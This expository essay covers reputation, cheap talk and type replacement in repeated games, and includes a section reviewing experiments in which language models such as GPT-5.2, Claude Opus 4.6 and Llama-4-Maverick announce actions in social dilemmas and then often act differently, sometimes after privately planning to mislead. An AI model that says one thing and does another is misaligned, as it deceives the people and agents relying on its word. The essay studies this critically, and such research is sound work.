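A few players who always defect make the threat useless. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* that cooperation almost disappears in large anonymous populations if some players may be committed to defection and their exact number is uncertain. To see why in a simplified version, suppose each of 1,000 players has a 5% chance of being a committed defector, and cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. An ordinary player who decides to defect in every round looks exactly like one more committed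 defector, so the others behave as they would with, say, 51 committed defectors instead of 50.

The number of committed defectors varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7, and equilibrium play cannot change sharply with one more defector at every possible number. Averaged over the possible numbers, one extra defector lowers the chance that a partner cooperates by at most about 5.8 percentage points. An ordinary player who always defects therefore loses at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, per round because partners cooperate less, and gains 1 in every round in which the player would otherwise have cooperated. In equilibrium, ordinary players can cooperate in no more than about 12% of rounds on average.

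| Players in the population | Highest possible average cooperation by ordinary players |
|---|---|
| 100 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 12% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% |

More patience would not help, because the discount factor does not appear in this calculation. Kreps and colleagues found that a small chance of the tit-for-tat type could sustain cooperation for most of a long game between two players, but in an anonymous crowd a small chance of a different type is enough to prevent cooperation.

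In *Communication and Community Enforcement* (2021), Sugaya and Wolitzky showed that costless messages between partners can restore cooperation in a large population that contains such defectors. Some arithmetic suggests why messages help so much when players can recognize one another. Among 1,000 players paired at random, any two meet about once in 999 rounds. At δ = 0.99, a punishment that far away has a weight of less than 0.0001, so a victim's own retaliation deters nobody. But if the victim names the cheat to the next partner, and everyone who hears the news passes it on, the number who know roughly doubles each round at first. After about 13 rounds nearly everyone knows, and a punishment then still has a weight of 0.88. The other players can shun the cheat and keep cooperating with one another.

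These reports are announcements about someone else's past conduct, and players can make them up freely. A cheat can accuse its victim, and a third player who hears both stories has no direct way to tell which is true. The scheme also requires that each name stay with the same player.

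## How language models treat their own announcements

A record of kept promises is useful to partners only if an agent's past conduct predicts its future conduct. The theory assumes this by giving each agent a persistent type. Researchers can test the assumption directly with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by putting copies of one model into many different games and comparing what the model announces with what it does.

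### Announcements assigned by the experimenters

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues tested nine models on six one-round games for groups of three to five. The researchers assigned the models' announcements themselves, which let them try every combination. Each prompt gave the rules, the action the model had publicly announced, and a summary of the other players' announcements. The model then chose its real action in private. The researchers asked each question five times and used the most common answer.

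On average, the models broke their own announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. The rates ranged from 29% for Qwen3-30B, a small model from Alibaba, to 68% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

A model whose actions did not depend on its own announcements would break 66.7% of them on average. The scenarios pair every possible announcement with every summary of the others' announcements, so such a model would match its announcement by chance half the time in the three games with two actions and a sixth of the time in the three games with six. GPT-5-mini broke exactly 66.7%, and most of the other models were within about 13 points of that. Their announcements seem to have had little effect on their actions.

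In the El Farol Bar game, players who go to the bar each gain 10 if fewer than half the group goes and lose 5 otherwise, while players who stay home get 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of what it had announced in every scenario with three or four players and in 90% of those with five. In about half of these cases, the switch would have lowered its own payoff if the others had done as they announced.

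The models broke their announcements in 73% of the cases where they could gain by doing so without harming the group, but in only 38% of the cases where the gain would come at the group's expense.

Shi and colleagues also had another model rate the explanations given for 20,428 broken announcements. Most showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise, and the researchers conclude that models usually break promises because they pursue payoffs without reflection, rather than to deceive. However, the researchers' prompts instructed each model to maximize its own payout and attributed to it a promise it had never made. The results are therefore better evidence of how much weight models give to such a statement than of how they treat their own commitments.

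### Announcements the models choose themselves

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, let the models write their own announcements and play the same six games repeatedly. They used GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic and Llama-4-Maverick from Meta. Groups of five agents played ten rounds, each with four steps:

1. Each agent privately writes down what it intends to do and what it will say.
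2. The agents announce their actions in turn, and each sees the announcements made before its own.
3. Each agent privately chooses its real action.
4. All agents see the announcements, actions and payoffs. Each then gives every other agent a trust score from 1 to 5, which it sees again when it plans the next round.

The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five were copies of the same model. Each figure covers 1,000 decisions.

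| Game | What each player decides | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Whether to order a cheap or an expensive dish when the group splits the bill | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol Bar | Whether to go to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half go | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | How many fish to take from a lake that collapses if the group takes too many | 74% | 54% | 10% |
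| Volunteer's Dilemma | Whether to give up a small gain so that the group avoids a large loss | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Public Goods | How many tokens to put into a shared pool | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest Link | How much effort to put into a project that pays according to the lowest effort | 15% | 0% | 25% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 0% to 98.6% for a single model, but the 0% is Claude's and the 98.6% is Llama's. Each model's own range is still wide.

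In about 79% of the broken announcements, the agent had announced something other than its private plan. The share was over 99% for GPT and Llama in the Diner's Dilemma but only 4.5% for GPT in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where GPT usually announced its plan and then changed it after hearing the others.

This behavior looks more deliberate than that in the one-round study, but the design may explain much of the difference. The first prompt asks separately what the agent will do and what it will say, which encourages it to consider giving different answers. Later prompts show the agent its plan again, so it may follow the plan partly to stay consistent. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect the computation that produces the action.

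### Changes over ten rounds

Shi and colleagues describe four patterns over time.

| Pattern | Example | Broken in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily high | GPT, Diner's Dilemma | 90% | 97% | 92% |
| Steadily high | Llama, El Farol Bar | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Quick fall | Claude, Diner's Dilemma | 100% | 6% | 21% |
| Quick fall | GPT, Public Goods | 97% | 62% | 5% |
| Quick fall | Claude, Public Goods | 100% | 17% | 8% |
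| Gradual fall | Llama, Weakest Link | 72% | 52% | 10% |
| Gradual fall | Claude, Tragedy of the Commons | 95% | 76% | 41% |
| Rise | GPT, Volunteer's Dilemma | 10% | 19% | 33% |

Greater honesty did not always mean greater cooperation. In Public Goods, each player starts with five tokens and chooses how many to contribute to a pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.5 and divide it equally among the players, so the average payoff is 5 plus half the average contribution. In the last round, GPT agents had an average payoff of 5.03, so they contributed almost nothing, and they mostly announced that they would. Claude agents were about equally truthful by then but averaged 6.07, so they contributed about two tokens each.

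In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude's agents became more honest but gained nothing from it, like the seller who only ever promises low quality and keeps that promise. At first they announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. Later they mostly admitted that they would order the expensive one, and their average payoff stayed at 2.00.

### Why a broken announcement need not mean defection

In the Diner's Dilemma, the expensive dish gives a diner 5 more in enjoyment than the cheap one and adds 6 to the bill. In a group of five that splits the bill, the diner pays only 1.20 of that 6 and so gains 3.80. Each diner gets 2 if everyone orders the expensive dish and 3 if everyone orders the cheap one.

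GPT and Llama broke their word about equally often in this game, in opposite directions.

| | GPT-5.2 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Usual announcement | Cheap | Expensive |
| Usual order | Expensive | Cheap |
| Announcements broken | 97% | 98% |
| Average payoff | 2.00 | 2.99 |
| Average trust score given to the others | 1.17 | 1.07 |

Llama agents cooperated in almost every round while announcing that they would not. They also gave one another nearly the lowest possible trust score despite this cooperation. The scale may have contributed, because it describes a score of 1 as "will definitely defect/lie", as if defecting and lying always went together.

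GPT and Llama would look the same in a record that showed only whether each agent had kept its word, but a partner who knew what they had ordered could have told them apart and ignored their announcements. It is unclear why Llama announced the expensive dish.

Llama's false announcements did more harm in the El Farol Bar game. Its agents announced that they would go to the bar and then stayed home, earning about 0 on average. Two of the five could have gone in every round and earned 10 each, but the group never used its announcements to decide which two would go.

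Announcements worked best for Claude in the Weakest Link. In this game, an agent that expects full effort from the others does best by making full effort too, so it loses nothing by announcing honestly. Every Claude agent announced full effort, made it, and earned the maximum of 5. GPT agents kept 85% of their announcements but averaged only 0.62, so mostly truthful announcements were not enough to bring them to a good equilibrium.

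### Groups that mix models

Shi and colleagues also placed one or two agents running one model in a group of agents running another. The next table gives average payoffs in the Diner's Dilemma when a single agent running a different model from the rest announced first.

| Single agent | Other four agents | Payoff of the single agent | Payoff of each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 |
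| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| Claude | GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| GPT | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |

The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten rounds. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else, with payoffs of 0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents.

Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk. On this account, Llama orders the cheap dish because the others announced it, then pays for their expensive ones. Some of the other results are hard to reconcile with this. In all-Llama groups, agents still ordered the cheap dish after four others announced the expensive one. When one Llama agent was grouped with four Claude agents, Claude's orders matched Llama's announcements 80% of the time, while Llama's orders matched Claude's announcements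 only 55% of the time. Llama may simply order the cheap dish more often than the other models, whatever the others announce.

Llama ordered differently depending on which models it was grouped with. Assuming the other four agents always ordered the expensive dish, the payoffs imply that a lone Llama agent ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT agents and 52% with Claude agents, compared with nearly 100% with other Llama agents.

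Llama agents did not always lose. When two of them played with three GPT agents, the Llama agents averaged 4.38 and the GPT agents 1.53. A large gap can also arise without any agent exploiting another. In the El Farol Bar game, a single Claude agent among four Llama agents earned 7.40 per round because the others stayed at home. The paper's main text describes the gaps in this game as minimal, but its appendix reports this one.

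### What a one-sentence message changes

A message can affect play even if nobody checks whether it was true. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small open models play four games for ten rounds each. One game was the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0). In half of the pairs, both players sent a one-sentence message before each round and saw the other's message before acting.

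Players switched to the other action after 63.8% of rounds without messages and 18.9% of rounds with them. In the dilemma, both players cooperated in 42% of rounds without messages and 72% with them, and the average payoff rose from 2.34 to 2.74.

Much of the improvement came from correcting a tendency to switch actions too often between rounds. A player choosing at random with fixed odds would switch at most half the time. Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3 switched more than 90% of the time, and most of their agents alternated between the two actions in every round. They did this even in a game where one action was better whatever the partner did. Messages cut switching by 83 percentage points for Qwen 2.5 and 74 for Granite 3.3, compared with 15 for Gemma 2 and 8 for Falcon 3.

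Lorè and colleagues tested whether the content of the messages mattered by replaying recorded games with the latest message changed or deleted. For Qwen, the partner's real message reduced the expected rate of switching by 13 points, compared with 7 for irrelevant sentences such as "The sky is blue." For Falcon, irrelevant sentences worked about as well as real messages. The latest message had almost no effect on Granite, so Granite's large improvement must have come from the exchange as a whole. Part of the benefit seems to come from having any extra text in the prompt.

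The models' responses to a message depended on what the partner had just done. When the partner said it would put its own score first instead of seeking mutual benefit, the message raised Gemma's expected switching by 12 points if the partner had just chosen the action that corresponds to cooperation in the dilemma. It lowered expected switching by 24 points if the partner had chosen the other action. People in Duffy and Feltovich's experiments also weighed their partners' messages against their actions, although switching is a different measure from cooperation.

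Lorè and colleagues also examined the internal activity of two of the models and found a direction in each that distinguished cooperative messages from self-serving ones. When they removed the component along this direction from one late layer of Qwen, its switching in the dilemma rose from 6% to 70%. They did not test whether removing a random component of the same kind would have a similar effect, so the result does not show that the meaning of the messages was responsible.

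Steady behavior is also different from honest behavior. An agent that promised to cooperate and then defected in every round would never switch.

### Records shown to new partners

When partners keep changing, cooperation depends on what each player can learn about a stranger. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared play with changing partners to repeated play between the same partners. They had six models play four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, and told each to maximize its own points. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

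| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| A single round | 0.07 |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 0.59 |
| New partners each round, with a record of their recent actions | 0.32 |
| The same, with the records of their past partners as well | 0.23 |
| A mediator that can act for players who choose to delegate | 0.70 |
| Binding contracts that set payments for particular actions | 0.80 |

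In theory, cooperation can be an equilibrium under every arrangement except the single round, but the models made poor use of their partners' records. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected, yet they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. An agent paired with such models has little reason to build a good record.

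The additional information about past partners should have helped models tell an unprovoked defection from a justified punishment. It may have made results worse, although the difference between 0.32 and 0.23 is within the reported margins of error. Tewolde and colleagues also found that models cooperated more in the reputation games when another round was less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Repeated play did much better. Its average payoff rose from 0.59 to 0.99 in a simulated population where models that earned more gradually replaced those that earned less.

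These records listed actions but no announcements, so the experiment does not show whether models would respond better to a record of kept promises. The experimenters also supplied only accurate records, so the players never had to decide whether to believe another agent's gossip.

### Whether a model has a type

A model that keeps its word in one game and breaks it in another may still have a stable type. An opportunist behaves this way because honesty gives it the highest payoff in some games but not in others. GPT-5.2 fits the opportunist type fairly well in the Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods, where it moved towards the action with the highest payoff for itself. Llama fits neither type in the Diner's Dilemma. An honest agent would have done what it announced, and an opportunist would not have ordered the cheap dish in nearly every round, giving up 3.80 in payoff each time.

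The 18 break rates in the table of single-model groups give a rough indication of how much a partner can learn from knowing which model it faces. Differences between the models' averages account for about 16% of the variation in these rates, and differences between the games' averages for about 35%. The remaining 49% depends on the combination of model and game. Even the models' ranking changes from game to game. Llama broke its word most often in five of the games but was by far the most reliable in the Tragedy of the Commons. GPT was less reliable than Claude in the Diner's Dilemma but more reliable in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

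The one-round study covers more models and suggests that a model's record of keeping its announcements may carry over between some games. In its groups of five, models that broke more announcements in the Tragedy of the Commons also tended to break more in the Weakest Link, with a correlation of 0.93 across the nine models. But between the Weakest Link and the El Farol Bar, the correlation was −0.66. Without Qwen3-30B, the most unusual model, the figures are 0.83 and −0.79. Models that ignored their announcements broke five-sixths of them in the Weakest Link and half in the El Farol Bar. Models that took some notice of their announcements tended to keep more of them in the Weakest Link and to act against them in the El Farol Bar. They shared a sensitivity to the announcement, which is not the same as honesty. Nine models are too few for precise estimates, and several of them are closely related.

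A partner who assumes that an agent has the same type in every game can become very confident and still be wrong. Suppose the partner thinks an agent is equally likely to be reliable, keeping 90% of its announcements, or unreliable, keeping 10%. It then watches Llama keep nine of ten announcements in the Tragedy of the Commons. The odds that Llama is reliable are now about 43 million to 1, so the partner puts the chance that Llama keeps its next announcement at about 90%. If the next game is the El Farol Bar, the actual chance is about 1%. Watching more rounds of the Tragedy of the Commons would have made the partner more confident that Llama is reliable, without correcting this error.

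For language models, a type has to describe how a model behaves in a particular kind of situation, and partners need a separate record for each kind. They can use a model's record in one kind of situation to predict its behavior in another only if they have evidence that its behavior in the two is correlated.

Kinds of situation are hard to separate, because the payoffs alone do not determine them. Lorè and colleagues presented the same games with six different stories. Messages made Gemma's behavior in the stag hunt steadier when the story was about business, and less steady when it was about a team. Llama's choice of dish depended on which other models were in the game. Instructions probably matter too. Both studies by Shi and colleagues prompted the models to maximize their own payoffs, and the same models might act differently if told to keep their promises.

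Reputations take longer to build when each one covers only a narrow kind of situation. In the trust game, the seller faced at most four rounds of distrust, but it could face up to 24 if it had to build a separate record in each of six kinds of situation.

If a reputation record groups announcements into broad kinds, an opportunist can build its record where it has little to gain by lying and exploit it elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.6 kept all 1,000 of its announcements in the Weakest Link, yet all 100 of its agents broke their first announcement in the Diner's Dilemma. Every trial began with a blank memory, so there is no sign that it was building trust in order to abuse it. But a partner who had relied on its Weakest Link record would have been misled just as badly.

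## What changes when the hidden type can be replaced

Partners learn less from a record of kept promises if someone else may have taken over the name since. Governments change, firms change owners, and a contractor may hand the business to a new manager without telling customers. Cripps and colleagues suggested that such changes can keep partners uncertain about an agent's type. These changes make a good record less valuable, but they also give a name with a bad record another chance.

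### A formula for reputation with replacement

The *replacement rate*, λ, is the probability per round that a newly drawn agent takes over a name. Suppose partners know this rate but cannot see when a change happens, and let q be the share of honest agents among the newcomers. Partners then revise their belief in two steps:

1. They see whether the agent kept its word and update their belief by Bayes' rule, as they would with a fixed type.
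2. They allow for a change before the next round. With probability 1 − λ the same agent is still there and the updated belief applies. With probability λ they face a newcomer, who is honest with probability q.

This gives

next reputation = (1 − λ) × updated belief + λq.

The updated belief lies between 0 and 1, so the reputation always stays between λq and 1 − λ + λq. With λ = 0.02 and q = 0.1, the floor is 0.002 and the ceiling is 0.982.

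The ceiling on reputation may be too low for trust. In the trust game, suppose that opportunists always promise high quality and then break their word, so a single kept promise proves that a seller is honest. Buyers trust a seller only if the seller's reputation is at least 0.6. With q = 0.1 the ceiling is 1 − 0.9λ, which is below 0.6 once λ exceeds about 0.44. Above that rate, buyers won't trust a seller with even a perfect record, because they think it too likely that the honest seller from last round has been replaced.

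If opportunists keep their word half the time, each kept promise is weaker evidence, but buyers also face less risk. A reputation of 0.2 is enough for buyers to trust a seller, because the chance of high quality is then 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. A long run of kept promises can raise a reputation to this level if λ is below about 0.57.

With fixed types, one broken promise permanently reduces the seller's reputation to zero. If types can be replaced, with λ = 0.02, it falls only to the floor of 0.002, and the seller can rebuild it. The table continues the example in which opportunists keep their word half the time.

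| Promises kept since the betrayal | Reputation | Chance of high quality next round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 7 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

Buyers trust the seller again after seven kept promises because they have become more confident that the seller who cheated them has been replaced. An honest seller in this example never breaks a promise, so buyers still believe that the one who cheated them was dishonest.

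The speed of recovery depends on how often sellers change.

| Replacement rate | Reputation just after a betrayal | Kept promises needed to regain trust | Highest reputation a run of kept promises can approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 11 | 0.998 |
| 0.02 | 0.002 | 7 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 4 | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | never | 0.18 |

Buyers forgive sooner when sellers' types change more often, but they trust a spotless record less. At λ = 0.6, they forget so quickly that a seller can never build up enough evidence.

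Reputations also change when buyers see nothing. In each round without news, the gap between a seller's reputation and q, the reputation of an unknown newcomer, shrinks by a fraction λ. With λ = 0.02 and q = 0.1, a reputation of 0.9 falls to about 0.5 after 34 such rounds, because by then there is an even chance that the original seller has left. A disgraced contractor whom nobody hires gradually recovers, but only to 0.1, and so stays out of work if customers would not hire a newcomer either.

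### The incentives of an agent that may not stay

Replacement also changes how an agent behaves, because an agent that expects to leave soon has less to lose from a bad reputation. Firms like to advertise that they are a lasting part of their communities, and Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, remark that few customers would respond to a firm that advertised it would soon be gone.

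Suppose an agent cares only about payoffs during its own tenure. It values the next round at δ if it is still there and at nothing if it is not, so its effective discount factor is δ(1 − λ). With trigger strategies, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma requires an effective discount factor of at least 0.5. At δ = 0.8 this means

0.8(1 − λ) ≥ 0.5,

so cooperation fails once λ exceeds 0.375. The same limit applies to the seller in the trust game, which also needs a discount factor of 0.5. Greater patience helps only up to a point. At δ = 0.95 the limit is about 0.47, and no agent, however patient, will cooperate above 0.5.

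If a company outlives its agents, owns the name, collects the profits and decides what each agent does, its discount factor stays at 0.8 no matter how often the agents change. But if the agents make their own decisions and care only about their payoffs during their own tenure, the company's patience affects their behavior only if the company can reward or punish them.

The agent's partner has to consider who might replace the agent. Suppose Ana will stay in the dilemma indefinitely, but someone else may take Ben's place before each round. Nine in ten newcomers always defect, and the rest use the trigger strategy. At δ = 0.8, Ana stops cooperating once λ exceeds about 0.29. A newcomer might cheat her in the next round and end the cooperation anyway, so she prefers to defect first and take the 5. When λ is between 0.29 and 0.375, Ben would still be willing to cooperate, but Ana wouldn't.

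### Erratic betrayal and gradual recovery

The recovery table assumed that opportunists keep their word half the time. Phelan (2006), in *Public trust and government betrayal*, worked out how an opportunist chooses to behave when it knows its reputation can recover.

In his model, households decide each period whether to produce, and the government then either taxes their output at a fixed rate or confiscates all of it. A trustworthy government can only tax, while an opportunistic one can do either. The government's type occasionally changes, and households cannot see when it does. Suppose a household's output is worth 10 and costs 3 to produce, and the tax rate is 50%. The household gains 2 if the government taxes and loses 3 if it confiscates, the same as the buyer's payoffs in the trust game. The household is therefore willing to produce if the probability of confiscation is at most 0.4.

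Phelan concentrates on equilibria in which behavior depends on the past only through the government's reputation. If types never changed, a patient opportunistic government would tax in every period, because one confiscation would reveal its type and end production forever. Any chance of a change in type, however small, eliminates this outcome. Phelan's argument rules out both of the simple policies an opportunist might follow:

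- If opportunistic governments always taxed, households would have no reason to fear them and would produce even just after a confiscation. Confiscating would then cost the government nothing, so it would confiscate.
- If opportunistic governments always confiscated, one period of restraint would prove a government trustworthy. Just after a betrayal, when few households produce, an opportunist would give up almost nothing by showing restraint and would gain an excellent reputation.

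An opportunistic government therefore randomizes until its reputation reaches 0.6. It confiscates just often enough to keep the overall probability of confiscation at 0.4, which leaves households indifferent about producing. Just enough of them produce to leave the government indifferent about confiscating. Since restraint had a probability of 0.6, observing it divides the reputation by 0.6, and the formula becomes

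next reputation = (1 − λ) × reputation ÷ 0.6 + λq.

The next table again uses λ = 0.02 and q = 0.1, and assumes a government that puts a weight of 0.95 on the next period.

| Periods of restraint since the last confiscation | Reputation | Chance that an opportunistic government confiscates | Overall chance of confiscation | Households that produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 40% | 40% | 47% |
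| 1 | 0.005 | 40% | 40% | 72% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 40% | 40% | 85% |
| 5 | 0.06 | 42% | 40% | 98% |
| 9 | 0.42 | 69% | 40% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.69 | 100% | 31% | 100% |
| 11 | 0.98 | 100% | 2% | 100% |

Production recovers much faster than the government's reputation. After five periods without confiscation, 98% of households produce, although they still think the government is almost certainly opportunistic. They produce because even an opportunistic government will probably not confiscate this time.

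Once reputation passes 0.6, every household produces, so an opportunistic government has no reason to wait and confiscates at the first opportunity. A government that doesn't confiscate at that point is almost certainly trustworthy, at least for now.

Most recoveries in the example fail. Each of the first ten periods has a 40% chance of confiscation, so the probability of getting through all ten without confiscation is 0.6¹⁰, or about 1 in 165.

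Phelan built the model to explain why governments betray public trust erratically, why trust returns only gradually, and why governments with recent betrayals are more likely to betray again. An earlier version of the paper, *Public Trust and Government Betrayal* (Phelan, 2001), gives examples of long calm periods that ended suddenly with events such as Brazil's freeze on bank accounts and Argentina's devaluations. Phelan acknowledges that the model cannot explain why trust sometimes falls before a betrayal. He suspects that trust would fall beforehand in a version where households could see a fiscal crisis coming.

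The erratic behavior also depends on the choice of equilibrium. In another equilibrium of the same game, no household produces for about ten periods after a confiscation, whatever the government does, and then all of them produce. With the numbers in the example, the prospect of losing revenue for that long stops an opportunistic government from ever confiscating. Households coordinate on a punishment of fixed length, so the government cannot shorten it by improving its reputation.

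Phelan's results require types to change rarely enough that a household certain the government was trustworthy last period is still willing to produce in this one. If one newcomer in ten is trustworthy, λ must be below about 0.44, as noted earlier. However, rarer changes slow the recovery of reputation, which takes 14 periods of restraint to pass 0.6 at λ = 0.002, compared with 10 at λ = 0.02. As trustworthy newcomers become vanishingly rare, the recovery time grows without limit, but if the government is patient, some households still produce immediately after a betrayal.

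### Why effort may depend on occasional replacement

In Phelan's model, households hope the government is better than an ordinary opportunist. *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2001) studies customers who fear that a firm is worse than an ordinary one. A competent firm can choose high or low effort, but an inept firm can make only low effort. Customers see noisy signals of effort, and a competent firm works hard to distinguish itself from inept ones.

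This motive cannot last if types are fixed. Wolitzky (2024) explains why in *Reputation in Markets*, another set of MIT lecture slides, using a version in which the price equals the quality customers expect. If competent firms always worked hard, one with an excellent reputation could stop and lose almost nothing, as in the earlier example of premium and basic products. Customers would therefore be wrong to expect high effort from it.

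The problem then spreads to lower reputations. A competent firm that makes no effort is no better for customers than an inept one, so customers won't pay more for a better reputation, and the firm has no reason to build one. When types are fixed, every equilibrium without randomization has the competent firm making no effort.

If owners can be replaced, customers never become certain of the current owner's type. In the restaurant example, meals are good 90% of the time after high effort and 30% of the time after low effort. Suppose that half of all new owners are competent and always work hard. The table shows how much a bad meal hurts a restaurant whose reputation is at the upper limit that a run of good meals can approach.

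| Replacement rate | Highest reputation | Difference in next round's reputation between a good and a bad meal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.005 |
| 0.02 | 0.985 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

A bad meal lowers a restaurant's price most when owners change at an intermediate rate. If owners rarely change, customers are too confident for one bad meal to matter, and if owners change almost every round, customers have little reason to care how the last one cooked. If a good meal is worth 1 to a customer, the price is 0.3 plus 0.6 times the restaurant's reputation. At λ = 0.1, a bad meal lowers the next price by about 0.18, and low effort, which makes a bad meal 60 percentage points more likely, lowers it by about 0.11 on average. An owner's whole incentive also depends on later rounds and the chance of leaving, which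 these figures leave out.

Wolitzky presents a similar general result. For any replacement rate strictly between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which competent firms always work hard, provided the cost of effort is low enough. At a rate of 1, no such equilibrium exists. Replacement makes effort possible but doesn't guarantee it, because there is always another equilibrium in which no firm works hard. If customers expect low effort from every firm, reputation doesn't affect the price, so no firm has a reason to protect it.

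The conclusion that firms exert high effort only if types can be replaced depends on which types customers consider possible. If customers think a patient seller might be committed to high quality, the seller can gain from its reputation even when types are fixed, because customers pay for the behavior of the type it imitates. In Mailath and Samuelson's model, no firm is committed to high effort, so a reputation for competence is valuable only while customers expect competent firms to choose high effort.

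Bengt Holmström's model of career concerns, which Wolitzky also describes, relies on uncertainty in a similar way. Nobody knows a worker's ability, including the worker, and employers pay a wage equal to the output they expect. Ability raises output even without effort, so employers always pay more for workers they think are able, and the worker makes an effort early on to look more able. If one year's output is as informative as everything employers knew before the worker started, the first year's output determines half of their new estimate of the worker's ability, but the tenth year's determines only 1/11. As employers become surer of the worker's ability, effort fades towards zero.

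If a worker's ability drifts at random, employers never finish learning about it, so the worker keeps making an effort. For example, if the yearly changes in ability have a variance 1% as large as the variance of the noise in output, the latest year's output always determines about 10% or more of employers' estimate of ability. More drift leads to more effort in Holmström's model, whereas replacing agents too often destroys the incentive to make an effort. This is because a newcomer shares only a name with the previous agent, while a worker whose ability drifts still has most of the ability that employers saw last year.

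Mailath and Samuelson also asked who would buy the reputation of a firm that leaves the market. They found that competent firms are most likely to buy average reputations and build them up. Inept firms prefer to buy either low reputations or high ones that they then run down.

The restaurant example suggests why. Ignoring replacement, a restaurant's reputation rises from 0.5 to 0.75 after a good meal and falls to 0.13 after a bad one, so the owner's competence greatly affects the name's future value. A reputation of 0.98 moves to 0.99 or 0.88, and one of 0.05 moves to 0.14 or 0.01. Competence makes less difference at these extremes, so a competent buyer has less reason to outbid an inept one there. If customers cannot see the sale, they may be most confident in a name when its new owner plans to exploit them.

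### How rare replacement has to be

A patient seller with a fixed type is sure to earn nearly its commitment payoff if buyers give some probability to a committed type. Two results show how much of this guarantee remains when types can change.

*Reputation and Impermanent Types* (Wiseman, 2006) revisits the chain store that may be a tough type, one that always fights its competitors, but lets the store switch between tough and weak. The store can sustain a reputation for toughness only if types persist to some minimum degree. Above that minimum, if there are many markets, periods in which competitors stay out alternate with periods in which they enter, because the store has to renew its reputation from time to time. If the markets never end, there is an equilibrium in which the store's payoff stays below its commitment payoff by at least a fixed margin, however patient the store is.

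*Impermanent types and permanent reputations* (Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson, 2012) reached a more favorable conclusion by letting replacement become rare (λ → 0) as the long-lived player becomes patient (δ → 1). It derived lower bounds on the player's payoff in every equilibrium, both at the start and after any history that can occur. Both bounds approach the commitment payoff if λ and δ approach their limits at suitable rates and partners consider a sufficiently rich set of types possible.

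Adapting the earlier count of rounds of distrust helps to explain both results. Suppose a fraction q of new sellers are committed to high quality, and an opportunist imitates them by supplying high quality in every round. In a round of distrust, the seller's reputation for being committed is multiplied by at least (1 − λ)/0.6. In other rounds it can fall, but by no more than a fraction λ. Because the reputation can never exceed 1, the long-run share of rounds in which buyers distrust the seller is at most

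ln(1 − λ) ÷ ln(0.6).

This is about 2% at λ = 0.01 and 21% at λ = 0.1. It doesn't depend on δ, so if λ stays fixed, greater patience may not eliminate the distrust. This is consistent with Wiseman's result.

The next table shows the lower bounds that this limit implies for the seller's average payoff when q = 0.1 and δ = 0.999. The seller cares only about its own tenure, so its effective discount factor is 0.999(1 − λ). Its commitment payoff is 1, and it can always get 0 by supplying low quality.

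| Replacement rate | Long-run share of distrust, at most | Floor from a reputation of 0.1 | Floor just after a betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 0.05 | 10% | 0.34 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 21% | 0 | 0 |

With fixed types, the last column would be 0 no matter how patient the seller was, because buyers who had seen one low-quality delivery could never again think the seller was committed. Rare replacement restores the incentive to behave well after a betrayal, because as replacement becomes rarer, the time needed to rebuild a reputation grows much more slowly than the seller's expected tenure. When λ falls from 0.001 to 0.00001, rebuilding goes from about 18 rounds of distrust to about 27, while the seller's tenure goes from 1,000 rounds to 100,000 on average.

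Ekmekci and colleagues add that their conditions hold if the game is played very frequently. Suppose a seller stays for five years on average. λ is 0.2 if the seller deals with buyers once a year, and about 0.004 if it deals with them every week. With weekly deals, the seller can rebuild its reputation in a small part of its tenure, assuming each weekly delivery is as informative as a yearly one.

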